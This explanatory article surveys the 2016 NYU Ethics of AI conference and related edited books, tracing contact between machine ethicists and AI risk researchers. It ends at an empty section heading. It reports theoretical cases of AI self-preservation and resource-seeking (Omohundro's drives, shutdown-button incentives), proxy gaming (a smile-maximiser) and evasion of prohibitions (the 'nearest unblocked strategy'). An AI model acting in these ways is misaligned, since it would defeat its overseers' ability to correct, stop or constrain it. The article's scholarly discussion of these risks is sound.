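# Conferences and edited books that brought machine ethicists and AI risk researchers together, 2016–2020

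## Who are machine ethicists and AI risk researchers?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when making decisions. AI risk research is the study of how highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. Both fields took shape in the 2000s and are about getting machines to behave well, but mostly different people worked in them. Machine ethicists were philosophers and computer scientists interested in near-future robots and software. AI risk researchers worried about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and about whether anyone could control it.

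Between 2016 and 2020, one conference and three edited books brought machine ethicists and AI risk researchers together, or could have. New York University held the conference, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in October 2016, and S. Matthew Liao, a philosopher at the university, edited the resulting book. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, edited a collection on AI safety and security in 2018, and Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das edited an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI in 2020. It is easy to look up who appeared in them, but harder to establish whether those people went on to read one another's work, which depends on knowing who belonged to which group.

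AI ethics is the wider study of the moral questions that AI raises, including bias, privacy, work and weapons. Most people who write on it are neither machine ethicists nor AI risk researchers. Many AI risk researchers work on AI alignment, or value alignment, which is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value.

### Machine ethics

In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit described an emerging field of building moral decision-making into computers and robots. Colin Allen is a philosopher of science and mind, Wendell Wallach a former computer consultant who became an ethicist at Yale, and Iva Smit a consultant with a doctorate in psychology. They distinguished the field from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. They began by arguing that because hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine and separate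 teams build its parts, sometimes nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to something new. Designers then cannot settle every choice in advance, so the machine needs some way to evaluate its own options.

Allen described driving from Texas to California and trying to buy fuel with a credit card he had not used on the way. The card company's computer flagged his account because a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home looked suspicious, and a human agent removed the flag after Allen explained. The incident did little harm, but the three asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

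James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the field much of its vocabulary. His paper *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) sorted machines by how ethics enters their behaviour, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) went through the types with examples. The lowest type is the ethical impact agent, whose actions simply have good or bad effects, as when a digital watch gets its owner to an appointment on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design. A cash machine, for example, has no notion of honesty but pays out the right amount because its makers designed it to. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a range of situations, apply general principles to it, and reach a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality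 and free will, as a normal adult human does.

Moor recommended aiming for explicit ethical agents. He thought full agents might never exist, and that implicit ones were not enough when armed drones were already flying where civilians lived. He answered the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics by pointing out that a chess program without consciousness plays good chess. He took machines' lack of common sense more seriously, calling it probably the strongest objection, because ethics relies heavily on ordinary knowledge of the world. The steps on his scale are very unequal. Winfield, a roboticist, wrote in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* that engineers were only beginning to build explicit agents and that a huge gulf separated these from full ones.

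*Moral machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) gave the first general overview of machine ethics, bringing together scattered work. Wallach and Allen rated tools on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither, and a thermostat has a small amount of both. They used the term "operational morality" for cases where designers can foresee nearly every situation and program the response. When designers can't do this, the machine needs ethical routines of its own, which Wallach and Allen called "functional morality". Full moral agency lies at the high end of both axes.

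They also classified the ways of building such a machine. In a top-down design, the engineer governs the machine's choices with rules or an ethical theory, such as the Ten Commandments or the utilitarian principle of the greatest good for the greatest number. Allen recalled in an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), published by the Austrian defence ministry (BMLV), that the idea began as a technical question about whether a computer could actually compute the theories of Kant or Bentham. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach doubted that it could do so in full. Even a utilitarian calculation requires extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of each action, and the computing load would be enormous.

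In a bottom-up design, the machine learns somewhat as a child does, by trying out courses of action and receiving rewards for praiseworthy ones, rather than following rules that someone has written down. The problem in 2009, as Wallach admitted, was that learning algorithms fell far short of what very young children can do. Allen and colleagues had also doubted that upbringing reliably makes even human beings moral. Wallach and Allen expected a working system to combine the approaches, and Wallach later described virtue ethics, the Aristotelian tradition centred on good character, as one such hybrid. Machine learning has since become far more powerful, and bottom-up design still has advocates. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, argued for it provided that designers pay close attention to the human practices in which a machine will operate.

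Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, edited *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection of essays from Cambridge University Press. Their own experiments illustrate what an explicit ethical agent was at the time. They chose a single medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. They gave a learning program four cases on which ethicists agreed. The program derived the rule that a health-care worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any breach of the duty to avoid harm, or a severe breach of the duty to do good. The rule also gave the accepted answer in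 the other 14 possible cases. The Andersons then used it in a prototype for elder care that decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to alert a supervisor.

The experiment used only 18 cases, so it proves little about messier situations. But it did produce a machine that could give a principle as the reason for its advice, which is what the Andersons wanted from an explicit agent.

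### AI risk research

AI risk researchers started from a different fear, that a machine with a harmless goal might be dangerous because it is good at pursuing that goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made the argument in general form. Suppose a system always takes the action that it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It predicts fewer paperclips if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire material and energy, because it could use them to make more paperclips. The programmer wrote none of this in, and the system need not value survival for its own sake. By a "drive", Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, and he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to alter their own goals.

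In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, split the case for AI risk into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine would not come to share human aims simply by being clever. Bostrom held this thesis "with some caveats". The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same means serve many ends. A sceptic can ask how closely a real AI system resembles an agent that plans consistently towards a fixed goal, since the argument is strongest for systems of that kind.

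If good aims do not come with intelligence, somebody has to supply them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that this is much harder than it looks. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "friendly AI" and set out to describe the design of a benevolent artificial mind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The difficulty is that human values seem to have no short description. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, argues this from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The items do not appear to reduce to one another, and many lack a simple definition that would let a program tell the valuable instances from the worthless ones, so the list will not fit on a page of code. This is an intuition more than a proof, and the entry admits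 that a definite answer would require settling what makes anything valuable at all.

A related claim is that value is fragile, so a specification that leaves out one important thing might lead to a future with almost nothing worth having. The outcome need not look evil. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives the example of a badly built AI that turns people into blobs of permanent pleasure. As a remedy, Yudkowsky preferred to have the system learn values from people in detail, though he thought even that was far from simple.

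Wallach and Yudkowsky both distrusted a short list of rules. Wallach feared that the machine could not do the moral calculation, while Yudkowsky feared that a machine that could calculate extremely well would carry out a faulty specification exactly as written.

### How the two groups differ

Wallach had known people on both sides from early on. Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan started the working group on technology and ethics at Yale that Wallach later chaired. In *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that funds work on AI risk, he said the two groups had different kinds of machine in mind. Machine ethicists asked how to introduce modest ethical procedures into limited machines, so that a machine in an unforeseen situation would weigh ethical considerations when choosing among its options. The friendly AI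 researchers presumed "very high order intelligence capabilities" and asked how to ensure that such a system's values matched human ones. They wanted something close to a guarantee, while machine ethicists expected machines to improve gradually and thought there would be time to learn along the way.

Early machine ethicists gave little consideration to catastrophic scenarios. In 2006, Allen and colleagues asserted without argument that advanced robots would neither enslave nor exterminate humanity. By 2009, Wallach was less dismissive, though he still placed the subject close to science fiction. He wrote that future machines might want to override their restraints, and saw this as a reason to build moral propensities into a system's foundations instead of adding them later.

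Wallach was an interested party. In the same interview he called machine ethics "the name of the game", because highly capable machines did not exist yet, and he regarded alignment researchers' first experiments as machine ethics experiments under another name. Ajay Vishwanath and Marija Slavkovik drew the line differently in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025). They noted that people often used the two terms interchangeably, and proposed that machine ethicists try to embed ethical theories in AI while alignment researchers try to make AI behave as people intend. Their distinction depends more on where the standard for a machine's behaviour comes from than on how powerful the machine is. Wallach's distinction fits 2016 to 2020 better, because the dispute over superintelligence still kept many people apart. But the difference Vishwanath and Slavkovik described also existed then, and it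 appears in the critique of value alignment that Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor wrote for Liao's book.

### Sorting people and tracing links

Few careers fit these descriptions neatly. Each speaker or author is classified by what they had mainly published on how machines should behave, counting only work that came out before the event or book. The topic of the talk or chapter itself doesn't count, because a machine ethicist who wrote about superintelligence for the occasion would then be classified as an AI risk researcher, which would hide the contact between the groups. Anyone who had published little in either field counts as neither.

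Five people are hard to place:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and most of his research has nothing to do with catastrophe. He counts as an AI risk researcher, because his earlier writing on how machines should behave was about value alignment.
- Francesca Rossi, also a computer scientist, made her name with work on preferences and constraints. She had begun to extend it to ethical principles by 2016 and counts as a machine ethicist.
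- Peter Railton is a moral philosopher who had written almost entirely about human morality. He counts as neither.
- Steve Petersen, a philosopher, had written on the ethics of making robot servants, which puts him outside both groups in 2016. He then published on superintelligence, so he counts as an AI risk researcher for the book of 2020.
- Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, worked on norms and values in software agents and counts as a machine ethicist, although much of her later writing is about the responsibilities of the people who build AI.

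Rossi and Dignum are the least secure of these, and a stricter judge would leave both outside.

People from the two groups can share a platform (by speaking at the same event or contributing to the same book), cite each other, or write something together. An organiser or editor creates the shared platform, and the guests only have to accept the invitation. Speakers may leave before the next session, and contributors to a book often finish their chapters without seeing anyone else's. A cross-citation, which is a reference by an author in one group to a work by an author in the other, requires the citing author to have read the work and found a use for it. Joint authors need a common problem and enough common language to write about it.

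The language is a real obstacle. Wallach told one audience that people in AI and in ethics use phrases such as "utilitarian function" in totally different ways, and often do not notice until they have argued for several hours. (In AI, a utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that can encode any goal whatever, while a utilitarian in ethics holds a particular view about what is good.)

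Attending the same conference may achieve little by itself. The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico, before the New York conference. As Wallach remembered it, he and Moor were the only two people there who had been active in machine ethics, and most of those who spoke of value alignment had little or no idea that the older field existed. When Wallach first heard Russell use the term "value alignment", he went up to him and said that it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics. Russell did not know what he meant. The exchange led to a joint project with a grant from the institute, and Russell and the computer scientist Bart Selman co-chaired three workshops with Wallach. Contact led to cooperation in this case, but it took a direct approach and outside money, and the workshops are not evidence that anyone changed whom they cited.

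Books had also brought the two groups together before 2016. Moor co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which had chapters by researchers from the Singularity Institute. *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) included a chapter on ethics by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It also had a chapter on the philosophical foundations of AI by Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, who had worked on using formal logic to prove that a robot will take only permissible actions.

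| Short name | Full title | Date | Host or editors | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU conference | Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | 14–15 October 2016 | New York University | Two-day conference |
| Yampolskiy collection | *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* | 2018 | Roman Yampolskiy | Edited book, CRC Press |
| Liao volume | *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 2020 | S. Matthew Liao | Edited book that grew out of the NYU conference, Oxford University Press |
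| Handbook | *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 2020 | Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das | Edited reference work, Oxford University Press |

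## Who spoke at the 2016 New York University conference, and what did they say?

Ned Block, David Chalmers and Liao, all philosophers at New York University (NYU), organised the conference, which took place on 14 and 15 October 2016. Block and Chalmers work mainly on the mind and consciousness, and Liao works in bioethics. Registration was free, and people could watch a live stream.

NYU's printed programme lists 26 speakers and panellists. Twenty-one gave 18 talks in five sessions, and the other five made up a closing panel. Four count as AI risk researchers: Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had written mostly about cosmology but had drawn up research priorities for safe AI with Russell. Three count as machine ethicists: Wallach, Rossi and Dignum. The remaining 19 came from other parts of philosophy, law, psychology and computer science. They include Meia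 Chita-Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, both of whom belonged to organisations concerned with AI risk but had published little on it.

The conference web page, NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists seven questions. One was how best to design AI that "aligns with human values", and the next was whether it is possible or desirable to build moral principles into AI systems. The organisers evidently saw these as related but separate problems. None of the seven is about catastrophe or loss of control. When the organisers wrote about the long-term future, their example was the moral status of the machines, so AI risk came up at the conference mostly through alignment.

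The wording about human values was added late. The same question refers to "morally beneficial AI" in a copy of the announcement dated 26 September, The Kurzweil Library's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and on the co-host's page, NYU Center for Bioethics' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The edit replaced a moral term with the alignment researchers' phrase, which is what Wallach, in his talk, accused engineers of doing. The organisers gave no reason for it, and it may mean little. The September announcement also listed Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and the writer Sam Harris, but neither is on the printed programme.

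| Session | Chair | Machine ethicists | AI risk researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics of AI: general issues (Friday, 10:00) | Chalmers | Dignum | Bostrom | LeCun |
| Ethics of specific technologies (Friday, 1:30) | Block | None | None | Asaro, Devlin, Dhar, Kolber |
| Building morality into machines (Friday, 4:00) | Liao | Rossi | None | Wolfram, Railton |
| Artificial intelligence and human values (Saturday, 9:00) | Chalmers | Wallach | Russell, Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark, Petersen |
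| Moral status of AI systems (Saturday, 1:30) | Block | None | None | Liao, Schwitzgebel, Garza, Basl, Sandler |
| Panel discussion (Saturday, 4:00) | Not given | None | None | Kahneman, Marcus, Schneider, Schmidhuber, Tallinn |

### Who sat with whom

Machine ethicists and AI risk researchers shared two of the five sessions. Bostrom and Dignum spoke one after the other on Friday morning. On Saturday morning, Wallach was the only machine ethicist in a three-hour session with Russell, Yudkowsky and Tegmark.

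The Friday afternoon session on building morality into machines was about the central question of machine ethics, but no AI risk researcher spoke in it. Wallach, the co-author of *Moral machines*, spoke the next day instead, in a different building. His talk, "Moral Machines: From Machine Ethics to Value Alignment", was the only one with both fields in its title. Both sessions were about how to get a machine to act on good standards. The AI risk researchers may have been in the audience on Friday, but there seems to be no record of whether they were.

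Two of the speakers, Wallach and Russell, had already met in Puerto Rico, and their cooperation did not depend on the New York conference. Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records a panel where Wallach, Russell, Rossi and Selman discussed the findings of a three-year project at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Since the project reported in 2018, it must have begun around the time of the conference or earlier.

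### Politics, teammates and a cake

Bostrom opened the conference with a talk on the political challenges of general AI. He wrote in his abstract that the technical challenges had recently begun to receive some attention. He proposed to describe an ideal way for the world to develop the technology, then more realistic scenarios that come close to it, and finally what various actors could do to help bring those scenarios about.

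Dignum followed with a talk about robots that work as people's teammates. She wanted designers to take account of moral, social and legal values both during the design process and in the algorithms the machine uses to deliberate. She said the right method of ethical reasoning would depend on the machine's autonomy and social awareness, which are close to the two axes in *Moral machines*. She added that ethics depends on culture and that people often leave it unspoken when they deliberate, so designers need ways to draw out their own values and those of other stakeholders. Bostrom, whose title included "legitimacy", dealt with a similar problem on the scale of a civilisation, but neither abstract mentions the other field.

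Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, gave a talk called "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" and supplied no abstract. According to *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016), LeCun thought very advanced AI was still a long way off. He compared the state of research to a chocolate cake for which people could make the icing and the cherry but had no idea how to make the cake. John Horgan, a science journalist who attended, gave part of the reason in Scientific American's *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?*: even the most celebrated deep-learning programs could not really learn on their own, and needed feedback from humans to know whether they were right.

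According to Conn, Bostrom separated mistakes that people can fix later from mistakes that they will make only once. LeCun's point about timing does not answer Bostrom's worry about the second type, because a mistake that nobody can correct is just as final if it is fifty years away. LeCun's view does support patience about particular safety proposals, because it is difficult to judge a safeguard for a machine that nobody knows how to build.

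### Building morality in, or letting machines learn it

Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padua, was interested in software that helps people make decisions. She wrote that humans often decide badly because of cognitive biases and trouble handling data, and that they need to be able to trust a system that helps them, which requires the system to act in a morally acceptable way. She suggested starting from the methods that computer scientists already use to represent preferences, since preferences and ethical theories both rank possible actions. The two rankings can differ, for example when a patient prefers one treatment and a professional code favors another. Rossi said it was not yet clear how to combine preferences with morality, either for one person or for a group. Alignment researchers who want machines to learn human preferences have the same difficulty, since a machine that has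 learned only what people want has no separate ranking for what is right.

Peter Railton disagreed with the title of his session. People usually ask how to build ethics into robots, but he thought they should ask how to build robots capable of moral learning. Part of his case came from AI, where general-purpose learning programs had acquired perceptual features, causal models and grammars that engineers had expected to build in. Some developmental psychologists were arguing that infants also learn language, causation and even the existence of other minds by general-purpose methods, without special inborn modules. Railton also argued from neuroscience that people learn to represent how good or bad things are and use these representations to simulate possible actions before choosing one. He said empathy, whether for other people or for one's future self, was crucial to this.

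If this is right, a machine might learn to evaluate situations without putting itself at the centre. Researchers would then need to find out what assumptions and capacities it must start with, and what kinds of experience would make its moral judgement more reliable. Railton accepted that full moral learning might be far off, but thought machines with some autonomy already needed part of it.

Railton's proposal is a bottom-up design in Wallach and Allen's sense. In 2009 they saw weak learning algorithms as the obstacle, and Railton presented evidence that the algorithms had since become much stronger. But people agree less about ethics than about grammar. Speakers of a language mostly agree about which sentences are correct, so a learner has a standard to converge on. Horgan reported in Scientific American that the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who was not a scheduled speaker, warned from the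 audience at some point that thousands of years of thought about ethics had produced profound disagreement.

Railton's proposal also resembles Yudkowsky's preference for having a system learn human values in detail. However, a machine that has learned its makers' values will share their mistakes, while one that has learned to make moral judgements might tell them they are wrong. A moral philosopher could count that as success. No alignment researchers were on the platform, but one would have wanted to know how to distinguish it from failure.

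Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, did not expect simple rules or a simple theory to work. He gave a mathematical reason in his talk, a transcript of which he published three days after the session as *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*. Gödel showed that any finite list of axioms for the whole numbers also fits other, stranger objects that mathematicians did not intend to describe. Wolfram thinks something more general is true of computation. Many programs are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. He said that any set of laws for an AI will therefore have unintended consequences, and that there is in theory no way to avoid them.

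Wolfram therefore proposed an "AI Constitution", a long, detailed document in a symbolic language that both people and machines can read. Its goals would have to come from human biology and history, because he thought no goals were ultimately right. The argument from irreducibility is weaker than he made it sound. It shows that no general method can predict every program, but engineers can restrict themselves to programs whose behaviour they can predict, and Wolfram himself said that traditional engineers do so. On Saturday morning Russell called for a "fundamental reorientation" of AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial, and said he would consider the arguments of people who disputed the need for it. He and Wolfram obviously disagreed about what anyone can prove, but they spoke in different sessions.

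In the session on specific technologies, Adam Kolber of Brooklyn Law School discussed TheDAO, an organisation that ran on smart contracts, which are agreements written as computer code that executes automatically. Earlier in 2016, someone had exploited a bug to drain more than $60 million from it. Many people defended the alleged hacker, arguing that the code was the contract and it allowed the withdrawal. Kolber replied that smart contract code should not always count as law. He did not present the case as one about alignment, but it was one of the conference's best examples for alignment researchers because it showed a machine following a faulty specification exactly as written, as Yudkowsky feared, even though the program was not intelligent. Kolber thought that an AI might one day interpret such contracts sensibly if people could give it the right motives.

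### Alignment and the languages of ethics

In Saturday's session, Yudkowsky said that popular debate had focused on who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He called this moot unless somebody first solves the alignment problem, which is how to get the machine to do what its owner intends. Otherwise, it hardly matters whether the owner is a responsible government or a reckless company. He concluded that researchers should develop a lasting exchange of technical proposals and criticism, and that avoiding an arms race should take priority over almost everything else. He seems to have ranked Bostrom's topic of the previous day below his own, but avoiding an arms race would require the cooperation that Bostrom wanted to plan for.

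The talk was a shorter version of one he had given at Stanford in May, which is the subject of MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Conn reported that he compared a badly designed AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which pursues a single goal whatever Mickey Mouse does, and multiplies. In the film, a sorcerer comes back and stops it.

In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) listed further reading on the difficulties. One topic is the shutdown button. If designers reward a machine for shutting down so that it won't resist, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Another is a fable about an AI that tries to produce smiles, which seems to behave well until it finds an easier way to get them than making people happy. A third is the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which designers forbid a harmful plan and a capable machine looks for the most similar plan they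 forgot to forbid.

These examples raise problems for both main approaches in machine ethics. A list of forbidden plans is a simple top-down design, and a machine that has learned to pursue a sign of happiness comes from a bottom-up one. Railton's moral learner could go wrong in the same way if it never experienced cases where looking good differed from being good. The threat is most serious for a machine that can search a vast number of plans, so it applies less to the limited robots that most machine ethicists had in mind.

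Chita-Tegmark and Tegmark wrote that people commonly ask how to align an AI's values with ours. They asked what we want in the first place, what we *want* to want, and what we should want. Tegmark told the audience that people who have no clue what they want are less likely to get it. Moral philosophers have long worked on this problem, but the Tegmarks approached it from physics and psychology.

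Wallach spoke after them, and his complaint applied fairly well to their talk. He wrote that engineers were now starting to put norms, laws and values into computers, and that there appeared to be "a concerted effort to discard the languages of ethics" in favour of value alignment. He compared this to the Enlightenment, when the word "self" replaced "soul". Much of his abstract is a list of concessions. He wrote that moral philosophers had failed in many ways, and in particular had never produced a clear procedure for moral judgement that a programmer could use as an algorithm. Engineers who did want moral analysis usually chose utilitarianism. He added that the machines they were building were "natural-born stoics", although a few AI theorists had noticed that logic without emotion can leave a machine insensitive to human values.

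Even so, Wallach wanted people to think about what they would lose before they discarded the languages of ethics. He did not say in his abstract what the loss would be. One likely loss is the ability to criticise a value. Engineers can use "value" to mean anything that somebody wants, and a person who has only that word cannot easily say that a want is cruel or unjust. Alignment researchers could reply that they avoid the older words because philosophers have never agreed on their meanings, and Wallach's concession about the missing algorithm supports that reply. He and Vallor later developed the criticism in their chapter for Liao's book.

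Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, gave the only talk whose abstract names another researcher. Sixteen of the 18 talks have abstracts, and his is a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Petersen took Bostrom's own assumptions and tried to show that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. The argument goes as follows:

1. Programmers cannot write a complex final goal directly into a machine, so a superintelligence must learn what its final goals are.
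2. To learn them it must reason about them, and reasoning about one's own values makes room for ethics.
3. Software can copy itself, exchange memories and change hardware, so there are no sharp lines between one artificial mind and another.
4. A superintelligence will notice this and see no sharp line between its own goals and the goals of others, which inclines it to be impartial.
5. To think about one's own ultimate aims with respect for everyone else's is arguably what ethics consists in, and a superintelligence would be extremely good at it.

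Petersen used Scrooge as an example in his talk. Scrooge had always wanted happiness, and the ghosts helped him see that friends and family would bring him more of it than money would. The example suits the second step because it shows that someone can keep a vague goal and still discover that they have badly misunderstood it. But a machine could also reason about its goal only to work out what its programmers meant, without asking whether the goal is good. A different weakness of the fourth step is that a machine might be perfectly impartial among programs and still see a sharp line between programs and people, because people cannot copy themselves or swap memories. Petersen claimed only that his argument moderates Bostrom's worry, and it may do so.

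No one from either group spoke in the afternoon session on moral status. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, gave a talk there that largely repeated the abstract of their paper *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015). They argued that some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any morally relevant way, and that people would owe them similar consideration, or even more, since a creator has obligations to what it creates. They also discussed the ethics of making cheerfully suicidal AIs that want nothing more than to die for human benefit. This raised an awkward question for alignment researchers, because such an AI might pass many tests of alignment, but building it might still be wrong if it had the moral status of a person.

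### What people said to each other

33rd Square, a technology blog, embedded six recordings, one for each session of talks and one for the final panel. The speakers in Wolfram's session also held a panel after their talks. Written accounts of these discussions give little detail. Wolfram published his full talk and a list of the questions that followed, but not his answers or the names of the people who asked. Two of the questions concern machine ethics: whether one can separate rules from principles in a way that a computer can handle, and how an AI can cope with contradictions in human ethical systems.

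Horgan's account is lively but not impartial. He described himself as compulsively sceptical and wrote the column as a joke about an artificial reporter with his own biases. He reported that in one of many discussions of trolley problems, which are dilemmas about whom to save, someone said that any sentient thing is worth more than any non-sentient thing. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that she would kill a bird to save the Grand Canyon. A man in the audience told Kate Devlin, who had spoken about sex robots, that the robots are immoral because masturbation is, and she disagreed with his premise. While Yudkowsky was explaining how hard it might be to switch off a superintelligent machine, a message from the university's wireless network kept covering his slides. He wailed, "I don't know how to turn off the Internet!" and a technician fixed the problem with a few keystrokes.

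Horgan thought worries about the goals of superintelligent machines were so hypothetical that they were silly. He was more concerned about a mismatch between the goals of ordinary citizens and those of the companies and government agencies that develop AI. He also reported that Wallach was worried about machines that reflect the biases of their engineers.

On the closing panel, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at NYU, raised an old problem in machine ethics. He said that computers lacked the common sense of a typical child and the abstract knowledge that ethical judgements require. Any teenager could tell the heroes of a film from the villains, he said, but a computer could not. Moor had already taken this objection seriously. The panel included no machine ethicist, and Horgan and Conn reported no reply from one.

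Conn came closest to showing the two groups in conversation. She quoted Yudkowsky as saying that AI is difficult in the way space probes are, because it is out of reach after launch, and wrote that Wallach "added" that people were building technology they could not effectively test. The two men agree on this, but she seems to have placed quotations from separate talks side by side. Her article opens with the AI risk researchers' concerns. It also appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which the Tegmarks represented at the conference. She wrote that most participants thought work on ethics and safety should start at once, but gave no count or survey.

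No known written account describes a machine ethicist and an AI risk researcher answering each other at the conference. None mentions a response by Russell or Yudkowsky to Wallach's complaint, or a reply from Bostrom to Petersen. The recordings may contain such exchanges, particularly those from Saturday morning.

People may have questioned Yudkowsky about ethics, since on the page for his talk he linked to material on "topics raised at the conference". He didn't say who had raised them. One topic was metaethics, the study of what makes moral claims true. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humans would mostly agree on wanting if they knew as much as the AI and thought as fast. He recommended this for the *second* AI ever built, and only if the designers were very confident that they could align a machine with such a complicated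 target. He would therefore leave the hardest moral questions until after the first machine, whereas Wallach and Rossi wanted ethics in the systems engineers were already building.

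## How does the book that followed the conference arrange its authors?

Oxford University Press published the hardback of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2020, four years after the conference. Liao, its editor, wrote a long introduction and the last chapter. The book has 17 chapters by 30 authors, in four parts. The table uses the titles from the printed contents page, omits three of the longer subtitles, and shows conference participants in italics. Schweitzer, a German bookseller, lists an earlier set of titles. Railton's chapter appears there as "Machine Morality: Building or Learning", which is close to the objection he made to his session's title in 2016.

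| Part | Chapter | Authors | First page |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Building Ethics into Machines | 1. Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial | *Railton* | 45 |
| | 2. The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem | Kamm | 79 |
| | 3. The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem | Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan | 109 |
| | 4. Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems | Loreggia, Mattei, *Rossi*, Venable | 127 |
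| | 5. Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse, and the AI Constitution | *Wolfram* | 155 |
| II. The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence | 6. Planning for Mass Unemployment: Precautionary Basic Income | James | 183 |
| | 7. Autonomous Weapons and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | *Asaro* | 212 |
| | 8. Near-Term Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Matrix | O'Neil, Gunn | 237 |
| | 9. The Ethics of the Artificial Lover | *Devlin* | 271 |
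| III. Long-Term Impact of Superintelligence | 10. Public Policy and Superintelligent AI | *Bostrom*, Dafoe, Flynn | 293 |
| | 11. Artificial Intelligence: A Binary Approach | *Russell* | 327 |
| | 12. Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems | Taylor, *Yudkowsky*, LaVictoire, Critch | 342 |
| | 13. Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue | *Wallach*, Vallor | 383 |
| | 14. Machines Learning Values | *Petersen* | 413 |
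| IV. Artificial Intelligence, Consciousness, and Moral Status | 15. How to Catch an AI Zombie | *Schneider* | 439 |
| | 16. Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom | *Schwitzgebel*, with *Garza* | 459 |
| | 17. The Moral Status and Rights of Artificial Intelligence | *Liao* | 480 |

### From the conference to the book

Of the 26 speakers and panellists on the conference programme, 14 are also listed as authors on the book's contents page. The other 12 are Basl, Chita-Tegmark, Dhar, Dignum, Kahneman, Kolber, LeCun, Marcus, Sandler, Schmidhuber, Tallinn and Max Tegmark. Kaufman (2021) says in *Resenha do livro Ethics of artificial intelligence, de Matthew Liao*, a review in a Brazilian journal, that only 12 of the authors had spoken at the conference, but her list of speakers leaves out Railton and Liao, who are both on the printed programme.

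People drop out of edited books for many reasons, so an absence doesn't mean that Liao left somebody out. The absences still matter, because Dignum was one of only three machine ethicists at the conference, and LeCun and Marcus were its best-known sceptics about what AI could do. Wallach and Vallor are probably the closest Part III has to sceptics. Kaufman reports that they expect engineers to keep designing AI for limited moral contexts for decades.

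The other 16 authors were not on the programme. Nine of them wrote with someone who was: Dafoe and Flynn with Bostrom; Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch with Yudkowsky; Loreggia, Mattei and Venable with Rossi; and Vallor with Wallach. The remaining seven are Kamm, James, O'Neil, Gunn, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Kamm did attend in 2016, and spoke in defence of the Grand Canyon.

Seven of the book's 17 chapters have more than one author, but none of the seven was co-written by a machine ethicist and an AI risk researcher. Wallach and Russell wrote separately, although they had already worked together.

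### Where the two groups appear

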